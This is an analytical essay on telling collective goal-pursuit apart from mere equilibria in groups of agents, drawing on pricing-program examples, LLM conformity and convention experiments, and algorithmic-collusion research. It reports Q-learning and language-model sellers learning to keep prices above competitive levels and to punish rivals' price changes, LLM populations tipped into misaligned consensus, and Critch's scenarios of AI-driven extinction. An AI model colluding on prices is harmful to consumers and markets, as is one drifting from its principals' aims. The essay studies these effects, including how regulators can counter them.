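*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* gives several reasons for doubting that any such test is objective. The same behaviour can fit both narrow and broad goals. A mouse that eats some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The calculations also become unmanageable when agents reason about each other. If two mice compete for one piece of cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects of it. Methods for such problems exist, but the work can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The paper concludes that a goal-directedness score describes how well a model fits a system.

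One of the paper's counterexamples is weak. In a grid with no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so the paper suggests that MEG would count any mouse there as seeking cheese. But the paper also states in a footnote that the mouse's score would be 0, the lowest possible.

As an alternative, the paper proposes realistic simulations with many agents. Researchers would vary the constraints and observe whether a pattern of behaviour persists or respects norms, without first specifying a goal. This would suit groups, because no one would have to decide beforehand which parts of the simulation form an agent. But observers would still have to decide what counts as the same pattern, which raises the question of narrow and broad goals again. The paper itself notes that people keep changing how they use AI agents, so a simulation may not resemble later conditions.

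Supporters of measurement already accept part of the criticism. MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision or an objective depends on the variables in the model. But once researchers have chosen the variables, the results are not arbitrary. In the voting simulation, treating countries as agents worked well under two rules and badly under the third, regardless of which result the researchers preferred. Interventions can also narrow down a goal. If someone replaces the cheese with a different piece and the mouse still goes for it, the mouse was not after that particular piece.

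### The tests applied to three systems

The table applies the tests to the pricing programs with fixed rules, the stocking program that retrains every month, and a team of language models playing Riedl's guessing game. Riedl did not run these tests, so the entries for the team are predictions based on how the game works.

| Test | Pricing programs at (4, 4) | Retrained stocking program | Guessing team |
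|---|---|---|---|
| **Intentional stance**: does a goal predict better than the mechanism? | No, the two rules predict more and are just as simple | No, the retraining rule is just as simple | Probably, because simulating ten language models takes far more work |
| **Causal test**: would the policy change if actions had different effects? | No | Yes, but in a way that fits matching demand and not the loss in the code | Probably, if the agents learned about the change |
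| **MEG**: how much does the goal improve predictions? | The maximum, but the goal concerns the programs' own outputs | The maximum for matching demand, and little for the loss in the code | More than zero if the totals approach the target more often than chance would explain |
| **Learning**: can it reach the goal in unknown surroundings? | No | Only if stock does not affect demand | Yes, within the game, since the target is hidden |
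| **Internal record**: can someone find the target and alter it? | No | Partly: the code contains a loss, but the stock does not settle where it is lowest | Only in each agent's own instructions |
| **List and Pettit**: does the group form consistent judgements of its own? | No | Not applicable to a single program | No, the agents never form a joint judgement |
| **Feedback**: does the group's result affect its members' choices? | No, each program reads only its rival's price | Not applicable to a single program | Yes, through "too high" and "too low" |

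## What an equilibrium predicts about attempts to change it

The guessing team gets feedback on its total, while the pricing programs see only each other's prices. This difference matters most when someone interferes with the stable state. If the state is only an equilibrium, we can predict the effect of the interference from the rules that produce the state. But if the group is pursuing the state, we should expect its members to use whatever means they have to keep it, including moves they would not otherwise make.

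### Four interventions on two pricing programs

Someone who wants to change the prices the two shops settle on could adjust a price, edit a number in one rule, stop a program from making its usual move, or replace a program. The pursuit view yields no predictions without a specific goal, so suppose the pair is trying to keep its average price at 4.

| Intervention | If (4, 4) is only an equilibrium | If the pair pursues an average of 4 |
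|---|---|---|
| **Displace the state**: set A's price to 9 for one day | Prices return to (4, 4) | The average returns to 4 |
| **Shift a parameter**: make program A add 3 instead of 2 | A settles at 5.33 and B at 4.67, an average of 5 | B cuts its price to 3.33 and A settles at 4.67, an average of 4 |
| **Block a path**: forbid A to charge more than 3 | B falls to 3.5, an average of 3.25 | B rises to 5, an average of 4 |
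| **Replace a member**: swap B for a program that always charges 6 | A rises to 5, an average of 5.5 | A falls to 2, an average of 4 |

Displacement does not distinguish the two views, because both predict a return to the stable state. After any of the other interventions, the equilibrium view predicts that the remaining rules will operate as before and determine the average. If the pair were pursuing an average of 4, at least one program would have to depart from its rule to restore that average.

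One of the two possible results is stronger evidence than the other. If B charges far more than its rule specifies, something besides the rule must be affecting its price. If the average drifts, the pair may have no goal, or it may have one but be unable to reach it, for example because neither program can calculate the average.

### A ball, a barrier and a robot

*The ground of optimization* compares a ball in a valley with the same ball and a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom. In an empty valley the robot makes no visible difference, because the ball rolls down anyway. But if someone builds a barrier across the slope, the ball on its own stops there, while a capable robot lifts the ball over. Similarly, a cube would stay put on a gentle slope unless the robot pushed it.

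As with the robot that moves a vase, a tiny change to this robot's memory could stop it or redirect it, such as to carry the ball to the highest point. No change that small to a valley without a robot would send a ball uphill. A system that contains a pursuer can therefore overcome more obstacles, but someone who finds the right part can redirect it with very little effort.

The essay concludes that optimization is a matter of degree, with the plain ball at the weak end of the scale and the robot further along. The barrier test can also mislead, because some passive systems get past barriers. Water running down the same valley would flow round a short wall. When a road closes, traffic still reaches the next town, because each driver takes another road for their own reasons. Getting past a barrier is evidence that a system is pursuing a goal only if its ordinary dynamics would not have taken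 it past. Working this out for a ball requires knowing the shape of the ground, while for a group of programs it requires knowing how each one responds to the others.

### Capping one shop's price

The two pricing rules are known, so a price cap makes a good test. Suppose a regulator forbids shop A from charging more than 3. The next day program B still responds to A's old price and charges 4. The day after, it charges 2 plus half of 3, which is 3.5. Program A's rule would now give 3.75, but the cap holds it at 3, so the prices stay at (3, 3.5).

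If the pair were pursuing an average price of 4, B would have to charge 5. With the customers described earlier, B would then sell 2 units and earn 10 a day, instead of selling 3.5 units and earning 12.25. Shop A's earnings would rise from 13.5 to 18. A program that served only shop B would have no reason to accept lower earnings, so a price of 5 would be good evidence that B was serving some other aim.

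If B charged 5 when A's price was capped at 3, that would not show which goal the shops had, because an average price of 4 and the highest combined earnings both require B to charge 5. If A can charge at most 2.5, the equilibrium price for B is 3.25, an average of 4 requires 5.5, and the highest combined earnings require 4.5. If the goal were instead for each price to be as close to 4 as possible, B would stay at 4 under both caps. An investigator therefore has to write down the candidate goals and their predictions before imposing the cap, since otherwise almost any price B chose would fit some goal. Programs that have learned to punish price cuts would need separate predictions.

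### Measuring the width of a basin

Displacements are usually easier to test than changes to the rules. A standard way to summarise the results is *basin stability*, which measures how stable a state is by the volume of its basin of attraction. *Ambient Forcing* (2022) credits Menck and colleagues with introducing it. The exact volume is usually too hard to calculate, so researchers start many simulations from random states and count the share that end in the attractor. If 80 out of 100 do, the estimate is 80 per cent, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. Engineers use the method on power grids, where a large disturbance can push the grid out of its normal operating state and into another attractor. One version disturbs only one node of the grid.

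The two programs each charge 6 if the rival's last price was above 4, and 2 otherwise. If each starting price is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, both exceed 4 in 36 per cent of cases, and the prices settle at (6, 6). They settle at (2, 2) in 16 per cent of cases and alternate forever in the other 48 per cent. If the starting prices instead range from 0 to 8, the shares are 25, 25 and 50 per cent, although the programs have not changed. If the prices are already at (6, 6) and someone resets only A's to a random price from 0 to 10, they return to (6, 6) 60 per cent of the time.

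So the basin stability of (6, 6) could be 36, 25 or 60 per cent, depending on the disturbances. *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (2015) notes that, in general, the class of disturbances has to be chosen beforehand and a single number cannot adequately describe a basin. A useful second number is the size of the smallest disturbance that prevents a return, which for (6, 6) is a cut of 2 in one price. *Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model* (2020), a study of climate tipping points, adds that the random starting states must cover the possibilities evenly. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (Schultz, 2016) tests the method on harder cases, including basins so finely interwoven that an arbitrarily small change to a disturbance can change whether the system returns. With such basins, even an accurate percentage gives little help in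 predicting the effect of a particular disturbance.

High basin stability is not evidence of pursuit. The original pricing programs score 100 per cent for (4, 4), while a mammal would score much lower for its blood's water content. Proverbio and colleagues distinguish *resilience*, the ability to keep functioning despite disturbances, from robustness to changes in a system's parameters. Basin stability measures resilience. Running more simulations to estimate it does not test for pursuit, because they all use the same rules and a test for pursuit has to change them.

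### A state that outlasts its cause

A group may also stay in a state after whatever put it there has gone. This can look like an effort to keep the state, but a single equation with no goal in it produces the same effect:

dx/dt = x − x³ + h

Here x is the state, dx/dt is its rate of change, and h is an outside pressure. When h is 0, the system has fixed points at −1, 0 and 1, and the outer two are attractors. If the system starts at −1 and someone slowly raises h, the lower attractor moves up and the unstable fixed point above it moves down to meet it. They meet where the curve x − x³ is level, which requires 1 − 3x² = 0, so x is about −0.577. At that point x − x³ is about −0.385, so once h exceeds about 0.385, the lower attractor no longer exists and the state climbs to the upper one.

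The table shows the system as h rises to 0.4 and then falls to −0.4, pausing at each value long enough for the state to settle.

| Pressure h | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State x** | −1 | −0.79 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1 | 0.79 | −1.16 |

h is 0 both before and after the pressure, but the state has moved from −1 to 1, so removing the pressure does not undo its effect. This dependence on history is called *hysteresis*. To bring the state back, someone has to push h below −0.385 or move x below 0 directly. A policy that only ends the original cause of a bad outcome can therefore fail even when nothing is defending the outcome.

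Groups of language models can behave this way too. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave each of 50 agents one of two opinions. They repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the others' opinions and asked which one it supported. The agents kept no memory of earlier steps. For almost all the models and topics, one formula fitted the probability that an agent would choose the first opinion:

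probability = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Here m is the first opinion's lead, from −1 to 1, β is how strongly the model tends to follow the majority, and h is now the model's own leaning. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. If β is above 1 and the leaning is weak enough, a majority can hold the opinion opposite to the leaning. When β is 2, for instance, this can happen for leanings of up to about 0.27 in either direction.

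Groups using Gemma 3 27B that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" consistently settled on self-identification. The researchers then added 35 stubborn agents that always supported biological sex classification. The group switched and did not switch back after the researchers withdrew these agents. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect.

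The formula explains the difference between the groups without assuming that the second was more committed to its view. With the values for the energy question, the formula has only one attractor, so that group had no other stable position. The formula also predicted fairly well how many stubborn agents it took to tip each group. The gender result is especially hard to explain by a collective goal, because the group settled into a position that its members individually leaned against.

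### Naming conventions among language models

A *convention* is a shared practice that works because everyone follows it, such as driving on the left. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether groups of language models would develop a convention and how hard it would be to overturn.

Each group usually contained 24 copies of one model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen copies simultaneously picked a letter from a list. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if not. Each copy's prompt described its last five interactions and included an instruction to maximise its own points. The prompt did not mention a wider group, and nothing rewarded agreement across the group.

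With ten letters to choose from, groups of all four models tested settled on a single letter, and three of the models did so within 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 copies also reached agreement. But some letters won more often than others, even when a copy with an empty memory had no preference. The researchers traced this bias in Llama 3.1 using two letters, Q and M. In its second interaction, a copy nearly always repeated its letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. By the third interaction, copies treated the two letters differently, most of all after two mismatches. A copy that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85 per cent of the time, while a copy with the letters reversed chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Over many interactions, such asymmetries made M the usual winner.

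The researchers then started groups in full agreement on one letter and added agents that always played the other. Everyone switched if the number of these committed agents was above a critical level, but with fewer the group stayed in a mixed state. The critical share ranged from 2 per cent for the weaker letter in Llama 3 groups to 67 per cent for the stronger letter in Llama 2 groups. In Llama 3.1 groups, agreement on the weaker letter collapsed even without committed agents. An earlier experiment with people found a threshold of 25 per cent.

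These results are what we would expect from an equilibrium. Each copy adapts to the partners it has recently met, and the convention lasts only while enough of those partners follow it. However, the experiment gave groups little opportunity to show that they were pursuing a collective goal, because the copies could not identify the committed agents, refuse to play with them or agree to hold out. An experiment that allowed these moves would be a stronger test.

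### Group size, rival conventions and networks

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied much larger groups. (This is Ariel Flint, who also led the naming experiment, not Alex Flint, who wrote about optimizing systems.) They recorded how likely each model was to choose each of two words given every possible memory, then used those probabilities to simulate groups. Above a certain size, which ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, groups that reached agreement always agreed on the same word.

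That word was not always the one a single agent preferred. A lone copy of Llama 3.1 favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". The simulation produces this reversal using only individual responses to individual memories, so the reversal does not require the group to have a preference of its own. A group can therefore produce a result that no member shows alone, without trying to bring it about.

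How hard a convention is to replace also depends on its rival. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) tested groups with a set of eight words for emotions. In groups made up of copies of one DeepSeek model, committed agents making up 3 per cent of the group could replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63 per cent. If a group were trying to keep its current word, it would have no obvious reason to resist one rival so much more than another.

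Committed agents could also overturn a convention in two steps, by first establishing a third word. Fewer than 10 per cent of these detours needed fewer committed agents in total than the direct route, but a few allowed changes that were otherwise impossible. The committed agents could often stop early, because once enough of the group had switched, the rest followed without further pressure, much as x keeps climbing after it passes 0 in the equation with no outside pressure.

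In these experiments any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) instead placed simulated agents on networks where each interacted only with its neighbours. One test used 10,000 agents on a network with a few highly connected *hubs* and many agents with few neighbours. The median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3 per cent when they occupied the hubs, 16 per cent when scattered at random, and 35 per cent when in the least connected positions.

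Changing the network sometimes changed the winning word. When 1,000 GPT-4o agents could all meet each other, "she" beat "he" in 95 per cent of runs. When each agent had only four fixed neighbours, "he" won 71 per cent of runs, and with 100,000 agents it won all of them. The agents and their rewards were the same, so this is a clear example of changed dynamics moving a stable state. Such reversals occurred in only 2 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement. In the other 40, changing the network did not reverse the outcome, but that does not show that the agents were pursuing a collective goal, because their response to their memories may favour the same word on every network.

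### Members who offset a policy for their own reasons

Although an equilibrium itself is not expected to work around a new rule, its members may do so for their own reasons. Sterman (2002), in *System Dynamics*, uses *policy resistance* for the tendency of a system's response to defeat a well-meant intervention. If police seize drugs, for example, the street price rises, which gives dealers a reason to bring in more. The dealers want money, and by pursuing it they partly restore the total supply, whether or not they care about it.

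Cournot's example of two owners of identical springs, who each sell 4 units at equilibrium, shows how to measure this effect. If a regulator limits one owner to 2 units and the price is still 12 minus total output, the other's best response is to sell 5, so the total falls only from 8 to 7. The second owner offsets half of the cut, despite wanting only profit. If the owners had been pursuing a total of 8, the second would have sold 6 units and earned 24 instead of 25.

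Compensation by one member for a restriction on another therefore does not by itself show that they share a goal. In the pricing example, self-interest lowers B's price, whereas pursuing an average of 4 would raise it, so the direction of B's response to the cap distinguishes the two motives. In the springs example, both motives would lead to an increase, and only its size distinguishes them. An investigator who did not know the demand for water could easily mistake the extra unit for evidence of a collective goal.

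Opposed goals can even hold a group at a state that is no member's goal. Suppose two programs control the temperature of an office. Each hour, the heating program closes a quarter of the shortfall below 24 degrees, and the cooling program removes a quarter of the excess over 16. The room settles at 20, where the heating program adds a degree an hour and the cooling program removes one. If someone warms the room to 24, it cools to 22 after one hour and 21 after two. If new equipment adds another degree of heat every hour, the room settles at 22 instead of warming indefinitely.

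This room returns to 20 degrees after a displacement and offsets much of an outside change. It even meets Heylighen's condition that holding a goal state should take energy, because both programs have to keep running to keep the room at 20. But each program's own target is 4 degrees away from 20. If the heating breaks down, the cooling program takes the room to 16. A pair of programs whose shared goal was 20 would cool less after the breakdown, and would have no reason to run the heating and cooling against each other.

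Policy resistance therefore does resemble the pursuit of a goal, because agents detect a change and act against it, sometimes in ways the policymaker did not foresee. A regulator who expects them to stay passive will be wrong. But each agent is correcting a gap between the world and its own target, and the group's state is where those corrections balance. Changing the members' targets or rewards moves that balance. In the office, lowering the heating target from 24 degrees to 20 would bring the room down from 20 degrees to 18, and the cooling program would do nothing to prevent it.

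### Replacing the members

In his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that some group processes do not depend much on who takes part. The essay tells several stories in which AI technology leads to human extinction, though no single person or machine causes it. In the definition quoted by Oregon State University's *AI alignment reading group*, such a process is "not particularly sensitive to which agents carry out which parts". Critch considers wars and economies fairly obvious examples. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, wrote in a comment as tkgilbert that roles such as producer and consumer explain these outcomes better than the particular firms that fill them.

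In one of Critch's scenarios, automated companies trade with each other until they form a self-sufficient web of production. He attributes this to competitive pressure to produce. One objection is that it is unclear when a company that really served its shareholders would start using its resources against their interests. The example of the two pricing shops partly answers this. Each program serves its owner by making a best response, yet both owners would earn more at (6, 6) than at (4, 4), so serving each owner well does not guarantee a good result for all of them. But the example does not show that competition would prevent owners from agreeing on something better when their lives were at stake, which Critch's stories also require.

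The shops' equilibrium survives a change of software only if the new programs still make the best response to the rival's price. If both owners buy such programs, the prices will return to (4, 4), however different the code. If B's new program always charges 6 instead, A settles at 5. Shop B then earns 18 a day, up from 16, so its owner has no reason to switch back. In a larger market, competition might drive out firms whose programs do not make the best response, but someone would have to show that it does. The choice of agent can matter too, because in the network experiments replacing a hub had far more effect than replacing an agent with few neighbours.

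Such a process survives the replacement of its members, as organisations that do have goals can. A charity may keep the same mission after all its original staff leave, because the people who remain choose and train their successors to serve it. The pricing equilibrium needs no such effort, since each new program faces the same customers and works out the same best response. To tell the two apart, an investigator could introduce a newcomer that does not fit and watch how the others respond. Colleagues at the charity might retrain or dismiss someone who ignored its mission, whereas program A only raises its own price to 5.

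## Pricing programs that return to high prices after a disturbance

The two shops' fixed programs don't discourage each other from cutting prices. Other pricing programs learn their own rules from the profits they earn, and pairs of them often settle well above the competitive price. If a researcher forces one of them to cut its price, the other cuts too, and then both return to their earlier prices. The pair seems to be defending its high price, which makes it a harder case than the pair that returns to (4, 4).

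### How Q-learning works

Most of these experiments use *Q-learning*, a method that keeps a table of values. Each row stands for a situation, which here means the two prices charged in the last period, and each column stands for a price the program could charge now. The value in a cell estimates the total profit from charging that price and then making the best choices afterwards. In each period, the program does three things:

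1. It finds the row for last period's prices.
2. It charges the price with the highest value in that row, or occasionally a random price, so that it can discover something better.
3. It observes its profit and updates the cell it used:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × highest value in the next row)

α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much next period's profit counts compared with this period's. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the old value is 5. If the program earns 0.3 and the highest value in the next row is 6, the new value is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 5.7) = 5.15. Learning is slow because only one cell changes per period. The program aims only at its own profit, and the formula does not include its rival's.

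### The 2020 experiment

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard version of the experiment. Two programs sold similar products that each cost 1 to supply, and customers could buy either product or neither. The competitive price, which is the Nash equilibrium if the sellers meet only once, was about 1.47 and gave each seller a profit of 0.223. The monopoly price, which maximises combined profit, was about 1.93 and gave each seller 0.338. The programs chose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97, so each program's table had 225 rows and 3,375 cells.

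The programs began by choosing prices at random and explored less over time. A session ended once neither program's preferred price in any row had changed for 100,000 periods, which typically took between 400,000 and several million periods. By then the programs were earning 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over competing firms, depending on how fast they learned and how much they explored. The average was 85 per cent in the setting the researchers studied most closely.

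In that setting, the researchers forced one program to make the price cut that would maximize its immediate profit. After one period, both programs went back to following their learned rules. The rival cut its own price, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first program's long-run profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

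### An equilibrium that contains enforcement

Economists usually reserve the word *collusion* for high prices sustained by a threat. Under a definition by Joseph Harrington, quoted in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), colluding firms use strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for departing. Firms can make such threats in a *repeated game*, where the same players meet repeatedly and can base each choice on what happened before.

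*Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) simplifies the market to two prices, competitive and monopoly, which makes the threat easy to calculate. The table shows one seller's profit in a single period.

| | Rival charges 1.93 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges 1.93** | 0.338 | 0.118 |
| **Seller charges 1.47** | 0.368 | 0.223 |

A single meeting is a prisoner's dilemma, with the low price as defection. But suppose both sellers follow a strategy called *win-stay lose-shift*, charging the high price if their prices matched in the previous period and the low price if they did not. A seller that cuts its price earns 0.368 instead of 0.338 in that period, but both sellers then charge the low price for one period and earn 0.223 each. With δ at 0.95, those two periods are worth 0.580 to the seller that cut its price, compared with 0.658 if it had not. The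 rival has reason to charge the low price too, because keeping its price high would earn it only 0.118 and the mismatch would bring another period of low prices.

This pair returns to its high price and penalises departures from it, but each seller's interest in its own profit explains everything it does. Enforcement therefore doesn't prove that there is a collective goal. The learned behaviour has three possible explanations: the prices may simply be an attractor, each program may have a punishing strategy, or the pair may be pursuing the highest combined profit. Some interventions would have different results depending on which explanation is correct.

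| Intervention | Only an attractor | A punishing strategy in each program | Pursuit of the highest combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Force one program to cut its price** | Prices return | The rival cuts, then prices may return | Prices return |
| **Force one program to raise its price** | Prices return by any route | Depends on which departures the strategy punishes | The rival follows or leaves its price alone |
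| **Let one program relearn against a fixed partner** | It may find a way to gain | It finds no way to gain, if the threat is strong enough | It does not gain at the pair's expense |

Calvano and colleagues chose the second explanation, partly because the high prices depended on memory and patience. When they reduced δ to 0.35, so that future punishment carried little weight, the profit gain fell to 16 per cent. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish a price cut, also ended up close to the competitive level. The gain was larger in settings where rivals responded to a cut more harshly.

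They also noted that after a small forced price cut, both programs set even lower prices before raising them again. They thought this would be hard to explain if the pair were just a stable system returning mechanically to its resting point. This argument is weak, because a stable system can move away from its resting point before returning to it. When prices come from a learned table, the pair's next prices can be anywhere in the range, including at the bottom.

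### Price wars after a price rise

Epivent and Lambin (2024) observed in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* that the programs also respond to price rises with aggressive price wars. This is hard to reconcile with a goal of maximizing combined profit, because a price rise can increase that profit. When both sellers charge 1.78, they earn about 0.646 between them. If only one raises its price to 1.93, the total rises to 0.657, and if the other follows, to 0.675.

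Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the test on 1,024 trained pairs. After they forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival cut its price in 960 of the pairs. The rival's price fell from 1.78 to about 1.51 on average, then recovered. Two sellers charging 1.51 would earn only 0.476 between them.

Epivent and Lambin also found that a pair of programs may settle on outcomes that are worse for both than the competitive equilibrium, and still punish departures from them. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, this happened when the range of available prices extended further below the competitive level, and the programs then punished price increases towards that level.

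Calvano and colleagues' results with unequal costs support the same conclusion. To maximise combined profit, the seller with lower costs would have to expand and the other would have to shrink. The programs instead settled on prices that gave the less efficient seller a disproportionate share of the gain and kept combined profit below its maximum. A seller pursuing only its own profit has an obvious reason to resist shrinking, whereas a pair pursuing only combined profit would have no reason to prefer one division of it over another.

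The price wars after price rises do not rule out a punishing strategy. In *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), the original team of Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied that even the textbook strategy of *grim trigger* punishes rises, because a seller using it charges the high price until anyone departs from it and then charges the competitive price forever. The team did find it puzzling that programs learning by trial and error would come to punish a rival for charging more.

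### Whether each program has a punishing strategy

With only two prices, there are 256 possible pairs of strategies, so den Boer and colleagues could check all of them for equilibria. In 1,000 simulations, both programs ended up with win-stay lose-shift in 41 per cent of cases and with grim trigger in 2.4 per cent. In another 3.6 per cent, both always charged the low price. In the remaining 53 per cent, the programs ended up with pairs of strategies that were not equilibria, although some of these pairs produced high prices. Den Boer and colleagues also showed that strategies without punishment can produce the same fall and recovery after a forced price cut.

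So a substantial minority of programs learned to punish, at least in this small market. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) likewise reports that the most successful Q-learning programs in a simplified market learned win-stay lose-shift. In the experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants could use a program that had learned to punish a departure for one period and then forgive it.

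The 15-price market has too many strategies to check individually, so Lopes de Moraes and De Losso turned learning off and studied the finished tables. They first reproduced the original result, with prices returning after a forced cut in 98 per cent of pairs. They then ran the same test on tables filled with random numbers instead of learned values, and prices returned in 70 per cent of trials.

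Prices return because two finished tables always produce the same next prices from the same last prices. With only 225 possible pairs of prices, the sequence must eventually repeat. If every starting pair leads to the same repeating sequence, called an attractor, prices go back to it after any disturbance. Of the trained pairs of tables, 89 per cent had a single attractor, and Calvano and colleagues had reported a similar figure of 92 per cent. Training shortened the return from about 14 periods to 5 and usually placed the attractor at a higher price. But the return itself is weak evidence of punishment, since it also happens with random tables.

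Two further tests also count against a general punishing strategy:

- **A rival that really does punish.** The researchers paired each program with a scripted seller that used grim trigger and began at the high price. Within four periods, 77 per cent of the programs undercut it, after which it charged the competitive price forever.
- **A new partner.** On a scale from 0 at the competitive price to 1 at the monopoly price, the original pairs averaged 0.669. When the researchers paired programs from different training runs, the average was 0.134. It was just as low for programs that had previously settled at the same price.

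The second test may be too strict. Two programs that both punish price cuts could return to high prices by different steps, and each might then respond to the other's steps with another cut. The result does show that whatever keeps prices high is mostly specific to a particular pair of programs. Calvano and colleagues had found much the same when they gave the programs new partners but let them keep learning. The profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent, then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time.

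### Leaving money on the table

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also found that the forced one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs. But a program that planned the best series of prices around its partner's reactions would have raised its profit by 17.5 per cent on average. Both programs were already making their best response in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

These figures are hard to compare with those of Calvano and colleagues, who judged that about half of their sessions ended in mutual best responses at the prices actually charged. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check covered only a single step away from the learned rule. They trained five pairs until the pairs' rules stopped changing, as in the original experiment, and the best plan still gained 10.4 per cent.

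In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, Courthoud (2021) held one pricing program's rule fixed and let the other program learn again. The retrained program learned to exploit its partner if the pair had been charging high prices, but retraining led to no better rule if the pair had been competing. The programs charging high prices had therefore passed up a profit at their partner's expense because they lacked experience with the profitable deviations. Someone who believes in a collective goal might see this restraint as loyalty, but it disappeared once a program had gained that experience.

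Courthoud also trained programs that could see only their own past prices. They still kept prices high, and after departing from the high price they lowered their own prices for a time. They could not have been responding to a rival's price cut, because they could not see the rival's price. Falling prices after a disturbance therefore do not show that one seller has detected the other's cut.

The defenders' best reply is that the high prices are not just a result of poor learning. In their 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues distinguish genuine collusion from *spurious* collusion, in which programs charge high prices because they have failed to learn that cutting them would be profitable. They produced spurious collusion by starting every value in the table too high, which made programs stop exploring too early. Programs without memory then settled on prices well above cost. With random exploration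 instead, the same programs learned to charge the lowest price above cost, and prices rose only for programs with both memory and patience. This is good evidence for the defenders' reply, but it doesn't show that the threats are strong enough to deter a well-planned deviation, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that they are not.

### Programs that learn faster

Even if Q-learning programs can collude, their collusion may not matter in practice. *Artificial Collusion* (*Management Science*, June 2026) concludes that they learn to collude only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective. It also notes that the experiments commit both firms to the same method, settings and start time, even though the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried did better. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* adds that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widely used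 in real pricing.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) addressed the speed problem with deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with neural networks. After each observation, these programs also update their estimates for similar prices, and they explore most where they are least certain. In the same kind of market, they could reach stable high prices within about 50,000 periods instead of roughly a million. If prices change once an hour, that is about six years instead of more than a century.

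In 36 per cent of Frick's simulations, learned punishments made a one-period deviation unprofitable. Where punishment did not deter such a deviation from high prices, the gain from deviating was typically only hundredths of a per cent. These results make it more plausible that individual programs punish deviations even when they do not use Q-learning, though a one-period test can miss the longer deviations that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found profitable.

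### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices without long training in a particular market. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) had copies of the open model DeepSeek-R1 set prices repeatedly. Each copy saw its own price, sales and profit but not the formula for demand. The researchers set each copy's patience by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit, and varied how much of its rivals' past prices it could see.

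| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more price data, one with less | 7% |
| Two short-sighted models | about 0% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |
| A patient model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |

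Repeated-game theory predicts the results for patience and data if the sellers have separate interests. A short-sighted seller gives little weight to future punishment, and a seller with poor data can't tell when to punish. These results are only moderate evidence against a collective goal, because a group with such a goal might also fail to reach it if a member lacked the information or the instructions to help. The higher price with three sellers is unexpected on either view. Keppo and colleagues do not claim to have identified the mechanism behind the high prices.

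*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer in which GPT-4 sellers charged more than the competitive price, especially when their instructions warned against actions that undermine profitability. Each seller kept written notes from one period to the next. When the researchers rewound a simulation and replaced a seller's notes with text about avoiding a price war, the seller charged more. This suggests that an individual seller's expectations of its rival affect its price.

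Fish and colleagues also found that sellers tended to charge more after a rival had charged more, and less after it had charged less, which they took as consistent with reward and punishment. But the two fixed pricing programs respond in the same direction, and more strongly, because each raises its price by half of any increase in the other's. In Garra's replication with DeepSeek-V3.1, the response was stronger under the instructions that led to lower prices, the opposite of what one would expect if the response were keeping prices high.

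### Simulated penalties

Garra then tested whether a regulator could bring the prices down, with seven runs for each combination of instructions and policy. Under the instructions that favoured high prices, sellers without a regulator charged 1.73 on average, compared with a competitive price of 1.47. A written warning that someone was monitoring the market reduced this to 1.58. The strongest non-structural policy deducted expected damages from each seller's profit, based on how much the seller had overcharged so far and the chance of detection. The sellers saw only the reduced profit, not the formula, and their average price fell to 1.51. On a scale from 0 (competition) to 1 (monopoly), the policy moved prices from 0.569 to 0.080.

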